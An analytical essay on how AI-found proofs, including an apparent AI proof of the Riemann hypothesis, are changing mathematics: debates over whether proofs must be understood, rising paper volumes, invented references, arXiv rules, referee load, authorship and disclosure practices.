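These all appeared within ten days of the release. They are a good sign that the proof has a structure people can follow, but a short text doesn't guarantee understanding, especially if it leaves steps out. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reported on 4 December that mathematicians were still trying to make sense of the proof. Alpöge thinks the difficulty shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts.

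The method was reused before people understood the proof. According to McBurnett, Axiom extended it within ten days to a more general form of the hypothesis that covers whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems.

### Must a proof be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand. In their view, a proof is special because it lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Outside their own specialities, mathematicians rely on colleagues, but in principle they can check an argument themselves. For most of history, proving a theorem also meant grasping the ideas that make it true, which other mathematicians could then build on.

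De Toffoli and Duede also question why mathematicians treat formal proof as the ideal. The standard explanation is that an ordinary proof is convincing, despite its gaps and small mistakes, because someone could in principle turn it into a formal one. That made formal proof look like a better version of ordinary proof. Now that AI can produce formal proofs that nobody understands, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should ask again what they want from a proof.

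People can use a statement once they know it is true, even if they don't understand its proof. Number theorists have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop the "if". The same was true of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Users don't have to take Alpöge's word for the result, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check. They still have to trust Lean and Mathlib, but mathematicians who cite a long proof from another field usually trust its author and referees.

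But the reply covers only the statement, so it doesn't help someone who wants to adapt the argument to a different problem, as Bloom and colleagues did after the unit-distance disproof. De Toffoli and Duede are right that an argument others can adapt is a large part of what mathematicians expect from a proof, and the Riemann code did not provide one in a readable form.

"Empty" is still too strong for a result that removes an assumption from so many theorems. The article's introduction also says that AI "proofs" have not given people insight, but the unit-distance disproof did, and people had simplified the ETH refutation within days. If the definition of a proof required people to understand it, an argument could become a proof without changing, once enough people had studied it. It is simpler to call it a proof from the start and say that nobody understands it yet.

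### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

Tao reaches a similar concern by asking what mathematicians should reward. Mathematics has many goals, including solving problems, building theories, training students and understanding the world. In the past, progress on one usually meant progress on the others. Work on a hard problem led to a new technique, a group of researchers formed around it, and the results went into textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a rough measure of progress on the other goals.

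Tao expects this measure to fail when AI makes solutions plentiful. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Proofs would pile up faster than people could check, write up, referee or work them into the theory of a field. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and organising results.

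AI is still uneven at this work. Tao finds that it often explains trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. In messages that Aaronson published, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture, called the paper containing OpenAI's proof impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz said that GPT-6 Astra had to assemble two of the paper's basic claims from passages scattered throughout the text.

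Tao worries that a perfectly smooth AI text will make hard and easy steps look the same, so readers will get through it quickly but learn little. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows which steps are hard.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, with proper credit to earlier work. By this rule, the Riemann proof was not ready in November, since Alpöge admitted to not having mastered the mathematics around it. The rule makes sense for journals, because a journal paper is supposed to explain something. But if it applied to all releases, it would have kept a correct and useful theorem from everyone until somebody could explain it, and kept the code from the people who shortened it.

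Tao quotes William Thurston, who argued in 1994 that the measure of success is whether mathematicians help people think more clearly about mathematics. That answers a sceptic's possible charge that mathematicians have begun to praise understanding only because machines now beat them at proving things. Braverman adds that it is not dishonest to change what one values when supply changes. If someone invented alchemy, for example, an appraiser could honestly lower the price of gold.

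## Do cheap papers degrade the literature?

If AI makes proofs plentiful, mathematicians can choose to value explanation more highly, but the number of papers is a more practical problem because somebody has to read them. Craven (2026) estimates in *Where will all the papers go?* that one mathematician with a language model could produce two papers a day on minor but useful questions, and read both carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. Few journals could get a referee's report on either paper in less than a month.

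Cheap papers can do four kinds of harm. They can contain false results, repeat known ones, fill the literature with true but trivial theorems, and use up referees' time. The evidence is uneven:

| Harm | Evidence in mathematics | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| False results | Errors in small samples of AI papers, but no error rate for the literature | Counts of invented references in biomedicine, machine learning and computational linguistics |
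| Duplicates | Single cases and one small test | No comparable counts |
| True but trivial papers | Moderators' impressions | Indirect measures, such as writing style and publication rates |
| Referees' time lost | One conference on algorithms | Submission counts at a management journal |

### How fast the number of papers is growing

Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double and then doubled again in two years, according to arXiv's figures for three Septembers in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions passed 30,000 for the first time in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026).

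| Month | Submissions to arXiv, all fields |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| March 2026 | More than 30,000 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The number of new mathematics papers rose later but very quickly. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2023* lists 2,965 mathematics papers for January of that year, plus 590 filed mainly under another subject. Craven counts 4,040 for January 2026 and 6,307 for August. The number rose 56 percent in those seven months, after rising at most 36 percent in the previous three years.

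The growth is uneven within mathematics too. Harlev (2026) points out in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that monthly submissions in combinatorics, one of the most affected fields, have almost doubled since 2025. Algebraic geometry has grown less but seems to be following. Harlev doesn't know whether the extra papers are bad or whether people are solving problems faster, and suspects some of both. The counts can't settle this, because the literature could grow without getting worse if the new papers were as good as the old ones.

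### Duplicates and trivial papers

Axiom's rediscovery of Mirsky's theorem shows how easily AI can duplicate a known result. In Google DeepMind's Aletheia study, eight of the 13 answers were already known. That is the closest thing to a duplication rate, but it comes from a list of old Erdős problems, so it is a poor guide to ordinary papers.

AI can also lead several people to the same new result at once. Harlev used AI to solve a significant problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with an adviser looking for the most natural form of the argument. Partway through, Harlev began to worry that someone else would publish first. Mathematicians mainly reward the first solution, so anyone who takes the time to write well risks losing the credit. Harlev compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person rushes because others might.

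arXiv reports an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope" and in "salami" papers, where authors split one piece of research into several articles (Gault 2026), but it gives no numbers for either. Counting trivial papers would be difficult because experts disagree about which theorems are trivial, and a minor lemma sometimes turns out to be what another mathematician needs.

The problem could get worse if AI also chose the questions. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, imagines one program that produces plausible research questions in bulk and another that tries to answer them. Even if the second program answered only a small percentage, they would produce a steady supply of papers. Paper mills are businesses that sell fake research papers to scientists, and they account for at least 2 percent of submissions across all the sciences. A mathematical mill could sell correct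 theorems, which would make it much harder to expose. Dolores-Cuenca presents this as a warning and does not report that such a mill exists.

### Do people who write with AI publish more?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of output. It used software to detect abstracts that AI had probably helped to write among 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. It counted an author's first such abstract as the start of their AI use, and compared their output before and after with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using it. Output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on the biology server bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN, which mostly hosts social science.

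*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that this method produces an apparent rise in output even when output has not changed. Suppose an author writes two papers a month on average, with random variation, and the software flags one paper in five at random. The month before the first flag by definition contains no flagged paper, so it tends to be a slow month, averaging 1.6 papers. Later months average the usual 2, so output appears to rise by 25 percent.

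Renault and colleagues then tested this on real arXiv data. Their reconstruction of the original method gave a rise in output of about 43 percent. Flagging papers at random still gave about 35 percent, and flagging abstracts that contained the words "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45 percent. The method gave about 12 percent even in a period before ChatGPT existed. AI may well have increased output, as Renault and colleagues accept, but the original study is not good evidence that it did. Its data also end two years before AI could write a respectable mathematics paper.

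### What happens to quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also found a pattern that doesn't depend on when an author adopted AI. Among papers with no sign of AI, those with longer sentences and words were more likely to appear in a refereed journal or conference, but among papers with signs of AI, they were less likely to. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Sophisticated prose used to be a weak sign of careful work, but AI has made it easy to produce.

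This probably applies to mathematics, but the study is a poor test of it. The study counted a paper as successful if it had been published by June 2024, and mathematics journals are so slow that many good papers from 2023 would have counted as failures.

The blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes a study of submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. Total submissions rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT's release, while the number with little or no AI-written text fell. By February 2026, most submissions were written with the help of AI. Papers with more AI text were harder to read and had more jargon.

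Mathematical writing has changed much less. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. They found 796 words, such as "underscore", whose use surged after 2022. Mathematics showed practically no effect, and the variety of its topics did not change either. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers papers up to September 2024, also found less sign of AI in mathematics than in computer science. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), however, found that abstracts became harder to read after 2022 across scientific fields, though by varying amounts.

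These results are reassuring about the period before 2026, but the number of mathematics papers began to rise sharply only after that. They also measure word use, and a false proof can use the same words as a correct one.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. These references are useful to researchers because a computer can count them and they show that an author didn't check the text.

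Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always left some references unmatched, but the share was stable until late 2022. The researchers attributed the increase since then to AI. By August 2025, this excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv. They estimate that nearly 147,000 invented references appeared in four large collections in 2025.

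Other studies each count affected papers in one field. The Next Web describes a *Lancet* study of biomedicine, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) covers the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers conferences in computational linguistics.

| Field | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 1 in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
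| Machine learning | 53 of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, or about 1 in 91 |
| Computational linguistics | 0.28 percent in 2024 and 2.59 percent in 2025, or about 1 in 39 |

Each study used a different method, so these rates aren't directly comparable. But they are all far too high for an error that careful authors almost never make, and the two studies that cover several years both found a steep rise.

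Reviewers seldom catch invented references. Each NeurIPS paper with invented references had passed three to five reviewers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 percent of the invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also found that when biology preprints were later published in journals, 85 percent of the invented references remained in the journal versions.

Invented references are probably less common in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found markedly higher rates in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields, although their method works less well on heavily mathematical papers. An invented reference in the introduction doesn't affect the theorem, but if the proof relies on one for a step, that step is unproved.

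A worse problem for mathematics is citing a real paper for a theorem it doesn't contain, as ChatGPT did with a paper by Guth in First Proof's June test. Zhao and colleagues think such citations are more common than invented ones, and there is no reliable way yet to detect them at scale.

### What arXiv has done

arXiv doesn't referee papers, but volunteer moderators check that submissions are of scholarly interest. In autumn 2025 it tightened its rules for review articles and position papers in computer science. 404 Media reports that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. Authors now have to show that a journal or conference has already refereed such a paper. The rule does not apply to mathematics or to papers with new results.

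Since January 2026, first-time authors in every field have needed an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address used to be enough.

In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence" that nobody checked, such as:

- references to papers that don't exist
- remarks from the model to its user, such as an offer to make changes
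- made-up data with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers

A moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it. The author can appeal. CERN Courier (2026) adds that arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. After the year ends, arXiv may accept only papers that have already passed peer review, typically until the author has submitted three.

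The high threshold protects people who use AI responsibly, and arXiv doesn't have to prove who wrote a sentence. But it also means the rule does little to keep out false mathematics. A wrong proof with real references and tidy prose doesn't meet the threshold, even if the author barely understood it.

Reese Richardson of Northwestern University, who studies research integrity, supports the aim but doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. Thousands of papers a year contain invented references, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the others have little reason to stop. The method used by Zhao and colleagues doesn't make enforcement easier, because it estimates how many references are invented without identifying which ones.

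There is little public record of enforcement. arXiv uses detection software and accepts complaints from readers. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that rejections have risen and that the number of papers held for review has risen even faster. But arXiv does not appear to have published how many authors it has banned, so outsiders can't tell whether Richardson is right.

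The endorsement rule may do more than the ban. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose arXiv papers contained invented references had published 62 percent fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and that 32 percent of them had published none. Many of these senior authors would have needed an endorsement under the new rule.

### What the extra papers cost referees

The best evidence on referees' time in a mathematical field comes from SODA, a leading conference on algorithms. Kretschmer (2026) reports in *On AI Disclosures* that SODA 2027 received about 50 percent more submissions than expected. At least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled were low-quality and relied heavily on AI.

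Kretschmer could reject six of the 12 without sending them to other reviewers. The other six were harder to spot. One got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but hadn't noticed that the later proofs had no substance. The people who submitted another paper admitted that they had never read it. They wanted to find out whether an AI-written paper could get past referees and planned to use the reviews to train their system.

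If submissions were 50 percent above expectations, a third of them were in excess of the expected number. Of Kretschmer's 42 submissions, 12 (29 percent) were bad AI papers, so such papers could account for most of the excess. But those 42 were one reviewer's share of one conference, and conferences attract more speculative submissions than journals do because they give decisions on a fixed date.

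Craven expects the number of available referees to shrink as the number of papers grows. Editors won't want to ask people who produce AI papers in bulk, so requests will go to the same human experts as before. Mathematicians have also refereed other people's papers because others referee theirs, but a language model that writes papers doesn't referee any in return.

### A thousand submissions

The share of published papers that are faulty rises when more submissions are faulty and when tired referees miss more of them. Suppose that journals receive 1,000 papers and that 10 percent have a faulty main result. If referees catch 90 percent of the faulty papers and journals accept everything else, they publish 900 sound papers and 10 faulty ones, so 1.1 percent of published papers are faulty.

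If another 1,000 papers are submitted, half of them faulty, referees will have 1,400 sound papers and 600 faulty ones to check. If they still catch 90 percent of the faulty ones, 60 will get through, but if the extra work lowers that rate to 70 percent, 180 will.

| Case | Sound papers published | Faulty papers published | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 more, half of them faulty | 1,400 | 60 | 4.1% |
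| The same, with overloaded referees | 1,400 | 180 | 11.4% |

All the inputs are invented, and nobody has measured them for mathematics. The calculation also assumes that journals accept every sound paper, however uninteresting, and that authors submit each paper only once. But authors often send a rejected paper elsewhere. If every paper rejected from the original 1,000 went to a second journal whose referees also caught 90 percent of the faulty ones, 19 faulty papers would get through instead of 10, and the faulty share would rise to 2.1 percent.

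Overloading referees can degrade the literature even if the new papers are no worse than the old ones. Suppose submissions double to 2,000, and 10 percent are faulty. If referees still catch 90 percent of the faulty papers, the faulty share of published papers stays at 1.1 percent. If they catch only 70 percent, it rises to 3.2 percent. If half the new papers are faulty, referees would have to catch more than 97 percent of all faulty papers to keep the share at 1.1 percent, while doing twice as much work.

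Even in the bad cases the literature gains something, because journals publish 500 more sound papers. They also publish 170 more faulty ones, and whether the gain is worth that depends on how easily readers can tell the two apart. A false theorem does the most damage when others build on it. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, raises this concern in a statement about the Leiden Declaration.

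### Checking by machine

A journal could require a Lean proof of each paper's main theorem. In the example, this would stop all 600 faulty papers if every formal statement matched the written one. But it would not filter out duplicates or trivial results, and referees would still have to judge 1,400 papers for novelty and interest, compared with the original 1,000 submissions.

They would also have to check that the formal statements match the headline claims, since by Buzzard's count about 13 percent of the formalised results in OpenAI's October release proved something else. Authors in fields that Mathlib barely covers would have to formalise many definitions first, which could take a lot of work without a strong AI system. No general mathematics journal appears to require Lean proofs yet. Journals could sensibly start by requiring them only for long AI-generated proofs in well-covered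 fields, where they are easiest to produce and save referees the most work.

Journals could also use AI to screen papers before people see them. *Flooded Zones Part 1* suggests that each journal train its own model for this. Suppose this filter stopped half the faulty papers in the example and let every sound one through. If referees then went back to catching 90 percent of the remaining faulty papers, 30 would get through, or 2.1 percent of all papers published. This assumes that the filter and the referees miss different errors. The benefit would be smaller if the filter mostly caught mistakes that referees would have found anyway.

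Liu's OSVerify has caught errors that other AI reviewers missed, so the results of screening depend heavily on the tool. Authors could also run the same filter themselves and revise a bad paper until it passed, much as the SODA authors hoped to learn from their reviews.

Some referees already use AI without waiting for a policy. Pangram, which makes software to detect AI text, estimated that AI had written 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR, a machine learning conference. An editor who wants an AI review can get one directly. If a referee submits one as their own, the editor wrongly believes that an expert has read the paper.

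### Submission limits

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, explained that a fairly small group of authors was submitting many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks.

arXiv's submission limit covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but it applies only to the person who submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out. Co-authors can therefore take turns submitting, and telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do so. Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, arguing that the pace of science should depend on how much research people are doing, but that arXiv has tied it to how much time volunteers have.

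In October, the first month of the limit, arXiv received 42,152 submissions, 4 percent more than in September and another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have been higher still without the limit, so one month can't show that the policy failed. But if a few prolific authors had been responsible for most of the growth, the total should have fallen. Either they found ways around the limit, or most of the growth comes from people who submit only one or two papers a month.

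Some refereed venues have adopted limits too. Harlev reports that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has introduced an annual quota for each author, and that ICLR has set one for 2027. Both venues are in machine learning, and neither has yet provided evidence about the effect on quality. A quota works best against trivial and "salami" papers, because it gives authors a reason to combine small results into a better paper. It does little to stop an author from submitting a single false proof.

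### Separate repositories and paid referees

AI-generated results could also go somewhere other than journals. Craven argues that companies don't need the career credit journals give, so referees have little reason to spend time on those companies' output. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a new website where mathematicians can discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-generated proofs in public.

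A separate site would keep AI papers out of journals' queues and make the status of each result clear. But it wouldn't provide readers to check the papers. OpenAI's October manuscripts already have their own repository, and most of those without Lean proofs still haven't been independently checked. The arrangement also depends on honesty, because someone who wants a publication can put their own name on an AI paper and send it to a journal.

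Paying referees would address the loss of reciprocity that Craven describes. First Proof's June test took about a day and a half of expert time per solution, or about $600 at a rate of $2,000 for a five-day week. Mathematicians posted 2,267 more papers in August than in January. Refereeing the additional papers would cost about $1.4 million a month if each went to only one journal and took as long to read as a First Proof solution, though many would take longer.

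Publishers could afford to pay for some refereeing, but payment can't quickly increase the number of experts in a specialised field. It might persuade existing experts to accept more requests, which would leave them less time for their own research. No mathematics journal appears to have tried paying referees in response to AI papers.

Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, would go further and do without journals. That would end the queue, but someone would still have to find the false papers. Harlev's proposal deals more directly with the cause. Hiring committees and journals would announce now which kinds of work they value, and reward those instead of the number of problems solved. Fewer people would submit quick papers if doing so no longer helped them get jobs.

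## Who is the author of a proof an AI found?

Hiring committees can reward explanation or careful checking only if they know who did it, and in mathematics they have mostly relied on the author list. Mathematicians expect an author to understand the argument, to have checked it and to answer for any mistakes. They also assume that the author found it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) states that results have authors "who take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness".

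Credit and responsibility used to go together, because it is hard to find a proof without understanding it. AI has separated them. Alpöge released a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis while admitting to not having mastered the mathematics around it. For the five results about Banach spaces, by contrast, a model found the proofs, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked them and take responsibility for them.

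Trombetti describes someone who gets a proof from an AI system after hundreds or thousands of prompts. That person chooses the problem, designs the prompts, guides the search and picks the final argument, while the system produces the mathematical text. The person's claim to authorship looks strong after a thousand prompts and weak after one, even though the finished paper could be the same.

### Rules about responsibility

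Publishers' rules do not allow an AI to be an author. In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, said that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for a paper and, because it is not a legal entity, cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) adopted COPE's statement, according to the AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Medical editors have the same rule in the ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*.

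The COPE statement dates from when language models mostly helped with prose. It requires authors to disclose AI used for writing, for images, or for collecting and analysing data. The list doesn't include finding a proof, so an author who read the rule strictly could decide not to disclose that an AI found one.

The London Mathematical Society (LMS) has closed this gap. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allows authors to submit proofs that AI wrote, but requires them to declare any use of AI, including for generating ideas and for constructing or verifying proofs. They must name the tool, describe what it did, and take full responsibility for the content. The LMS is much stricter with referees, who commit misconduct if they upload a manuscript to an AI tool for review, even to look for errors in a proof that AI wrote.

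arXiv holds every author responsible for the whole paper. Dietterich, quoted by Research Information, cited the site's code of conduct for this rule and said it applies "irrespective of how the contents were generated". arXiv bases its one-year bans on this rule, which also makes a co-author who contributed only a prompt responsible for every lemma.

Disclosure rules are getting more detailed. The American Physical Society now wants the AI tool's name and version, the kind of help it gave and the instructions it received, according to Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals*. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer has told the editorial board of one of its journals that AI statements will be compulsory for all new submissions by the end of the year.

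These rules establish who is responsible for a proof without settling who deserves credit for it. None of them requires an author to have found the proof. Someone who gets a complete proof from a model, checks every line and declares both facts can publish it under their own name in an LMS journal, if the editor accepts that use of AI.

### Five candidates

| Author | Can they answer for errors? | Is it honest about who found the proof? | Does it help a hiring committee? |
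|---|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the prompts | Only if they understand the proof and have checked it | Mostly, after a long exchange; hardly, after one prompt | Only with an account of what they did |
| The AI | No | Yes, if it worked alone | No |
| A company | Yes, by correcting or withdrawing papers | Partly, since it hides what individual people did | No |
| A human guarantor | Yes | Yes, if the paper credits the AI with the argument | Yes, as evidence of checking and explaining |
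| Nobody | No | Yes, about the absence of a human discoverer | No |

The person who prompts a model contributes more to some proofs than to others. Ryu spent hours correcting ChatGPT's attempts at Nesterov's method, so it would be strange to deny Ryu authorship. Liam Price gave a model Erdős problem 1196 in a single prompt and became one of eight authors of the resulting paper. Mathematicians usually list authors alphabetically, so the list does not show who did what.

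Tian and Narayanan prefer to name the parts of a proof that AI supplied rather than divide credit by percentage. They point out that the percentages would depend on whether one measured time, text, proof steps or originality. The contributions also depend on each other, as when a person's reduction makes an AI's lemma possible and the lemma then makes the rest of the proof possible. A two-line lemma can deserve a prominent mention if it removed the main obstacle.

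There is also no obvious point at which AI has done too much for a person to be the author. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A". Idrissi asks two or three other models to attack a promising argument and then reads it critically, without treating the models' agreement as settling whether it is correct. Someone who has checked a proof this way can reasonably answer for it, but that does not make them the person who found it.

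Naming the AI as author would be honest about who found the proof, but a sentence in the paper can do that too, and nobody could write to an AI author with a question.

OpenAI has come close to making the company the author. With its ten results in August, it argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent both the system's contribution and "the nature of genuine human intellectual work". Its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. In October, it did withdraw three papers and repair fourteen within days. But OpenAI sells the system it credits, so it benefits from being honest in this way. A referee with a question about a particular step also still needs a person who understands that part of the proof.

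Company authorship also raises legal questions, which theHigherGeometer asks without answering. Does an employee's proof belong to the employer? If AI output has no copyright, does anybody own an AI's proof, and do an author's moral rights apply at all? These questions matter less for credit than they seem to, because copyright protects only the wording of a proof. Anyone can use the theorem itself, and mathematicians give credit for theorems even though nobody owns them.

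The most radical answer comes from Giovanni Mongardi, quoted by theHigherGeometer, who thinks nobody could claim authorship of any result in a world where AI proves them, because it would be impossible to tell two kinds of people apart. One buys a finished paper, learns its content and perhaps rewrites it, which everyone condemns. The other gives a known question to a model, understands the answer and writes it up, which some people accept.

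Mongardi is right that a journal cannot tell these people apart from the paper alone. But the buyer has to hide where the paper came from, while the other person can disclose it. Authorship therefore depends on honest disclosure, but that is not a reason to abolish authorship. A paper with no author would also have nobody to answer readers' questions.

The best of the five options is a guarantor, a person who did not find the proof but has checked it and takes responsibility for it. The guarantor can be the person who wrote the prompts. The role is useful only if the guarantor says what they checked, because, as Tian and Narayanan note, accepting responsibility for a paper does not show that anyone has verified it. Journals could print "guarantor" beside a name without changing their rules on responsibility, and readers would no longer mistake that person for the discoverer.

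### The Leiden Declaration

The best-known attempt to settle these questions began in September 2025, when about 60 people met at Leiden University. Sixteen of them and their colleagues formed a working group that spent eight months writing a declaration and published it on 2 June 2026. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, reports that the writing was long and arduous. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Gizmodo that they had waited for full consensus before publishing.

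Alper and colleagues ask authors to do several things:

- describe the tools and computing resources they used in a separate section of the paper
- remain solely responsible for the correctness of the results and for the citations
- give credit to people and not to automated systems
- search actively for the earlier work behind an AI's output, and say so in the paper if they cannot attribute it properly
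- make refereeing easier, for example with formal proofs where these are feasible

In June 2026, the secretary general of the International Mathematical Union announced that the union had endorsed the Leiden Declaration (Sorger, 2026). The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society, the Mathlib Initiative, and an institute for computer-aided reasoning that Jeremy Avigad directs at Carnegie Mellon University later endorsed it too. Avigad's institute called the declaration's recommendations "intentionally modest". By late November, the declaration had 4,445 signatories.

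No one appears to have published a detailed rebuttal of Alper and colleagues, but several people hold views that conflict with parts of their position. OpenAI expressed respect for the signatories but took the opposite position on credit. If a model proves a theorem from a one-line prompt, Alper and colleagues would still credit humans, because they say AI obscures the "collective human labor" behind a result. That is a fair point about the thousands of mathematicians whose papers went into the training data, but it doesn't identify anyone who could go on the byline, so their rule works much better for responsibility than for credit.

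András Juhász of Oxford objects to proposals to keep AI away from certain problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Juhász imagines cancer researchers who decline a quick cure from AI because they value running experiments. Juhász argues that anyone who wants to exclude AI should explain how the public benefits from excluding it.

Although Juhász names no targets and the Leiden Declaration contains no ban, the two positions conflict over speed. Alper and colleagues suggest that preserving mathematicians' values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". For most theorems, a delay does the public very little harm, so the cancer comparison is weaker than it looks. The comparison is stronger for results that other work depends on.

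### One week in September

To find out what authors disclose, De Bie opened all 152 new arXiv submissions in two categories from 14 to 18 September 2026, including cross-listed papers. They had about 300 authors.

| AI statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
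| AI used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 152 | 100% |

More than a third of the papers reported using AI for the mathematics. De Bie thinks the true share is probably higher. The table puts the upper limit at 91 percent, which assumes that all 85 papers without a statement used AI this way. Among the 67 papers with a statement, the share was 79 percent, but people who have used AI have more reason to write one.

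The figures for the two fields were very similar, which is some reassurance about a sample of one week. The sample is still weak evidence about combinatorics, where the number of papers has grown much faster.

De Bie also wrote to each paper's authors, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. By the time of writing, he had received 33 replies, some of them written by AI. All the exchanges were pleasant. Several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision. One said that AI had found a link they had missed between their doctoral thesis and another of their papers. Some refused on principle to name the model they had used.

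Mathematicians may be more open about using AI than other researchers. *Publisher AI Policies Have Changed. Your Disclosure Practices Probably Haven’t* (Nair, 2026), a blog post from a company that sells services to authors, cites an analysis in which only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed AI use. De Bie's figure for disclosed use of any kind is 40 percent. The comparison is rough because the 75,000 papers go back to years when there was less AI use to disclose.

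### Should disclosure be compulsory?

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosures, based on experience at the algorithms conference SODA, which received a very large number of AI-heavy submissions for 2027. SODA already had a disclosure rule, but it was too vague to be useful. People who broke it wasted a lot of reviewers' time and rarely faced consequences, and few of those who followed it gave enough detail to help.

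The details of a disclosure matter because reviewers have to decide where to look. SODA guarantees only that reviewers will read the first ten pages, which helps explain how a paper with empty later proofs got good scores. If the paper had included a statement that AI wrote those proofs and no author had checked them, reviewers would have known what to read first. Kretschmer doesn't expect disclosure to solve everything, but was surprised by how many colleagues oppose it.

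Their best argument is that disclosure puts honest authors at a disadvantage. An anonymous comment on Hacker News' *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* argues that if AI gives people an advantage, those who admit to using it hurt their own prospects, particularly while people feel so strongly about AI. There is some support for this from medicine, where RheumNow reports that some authors have not disclosed their use of AI for fear of biased editors. A dishonest author runs little risk, because, as Dolores-Cuenca observes, software for detecting AI text is useless against someone who rewrites a paper in their own words.

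The objection is stronger against voluntary disclosure than against a rule that covers everyone. If every paper had to include a disclosure statement, even when no AI was used, anyone hiding AI use would have to lie. Journals would catch few of these lies, but they could retract a paper if evidence came out later.

A rule would not remove the bias. Guo (2026) says in *Evaluating mathematical merit* that referees should judge correctness by the same standard with or without AI. That is easy to accept in principle, but judgements of interest and novelty leave more room for prejudice. An editor could hide the statement until the referees had given a first opinion on importance, but would have to reveal it before they checked the proof. Kretschmer's proposal is worth adopting with such a safeguard, at least for papers in which AI supplied a proof.

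### A disclosure, stage by stage

Acuaviva and Acuaviva give an unusually complete account of how they got their results. It fits the four stages into which Tian and Narayanan divide research:

| Stage | What the paper discloses |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Tomasz Kania proposed two of the problems, Kevin Beanland two and Antonio Acuaviva one |
| Solution | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Codex agents generated the proofs; no mathematician supplied the next lemma or decided how to use an intermediate result |
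| Verification | The authors checked the mathematics and the references by reading; there is no formal proof |
| Articulation | The authors edited the text, fixed minor mistakes and put the original AI outputs on a website |

They also say that they chose which outputs to pursue and take responsibility for the final text and its correctness. Readers therefore know that the ideas came from a model and that two people vouch for the text. Anyone can check the original outputs to see how much the authors changed.

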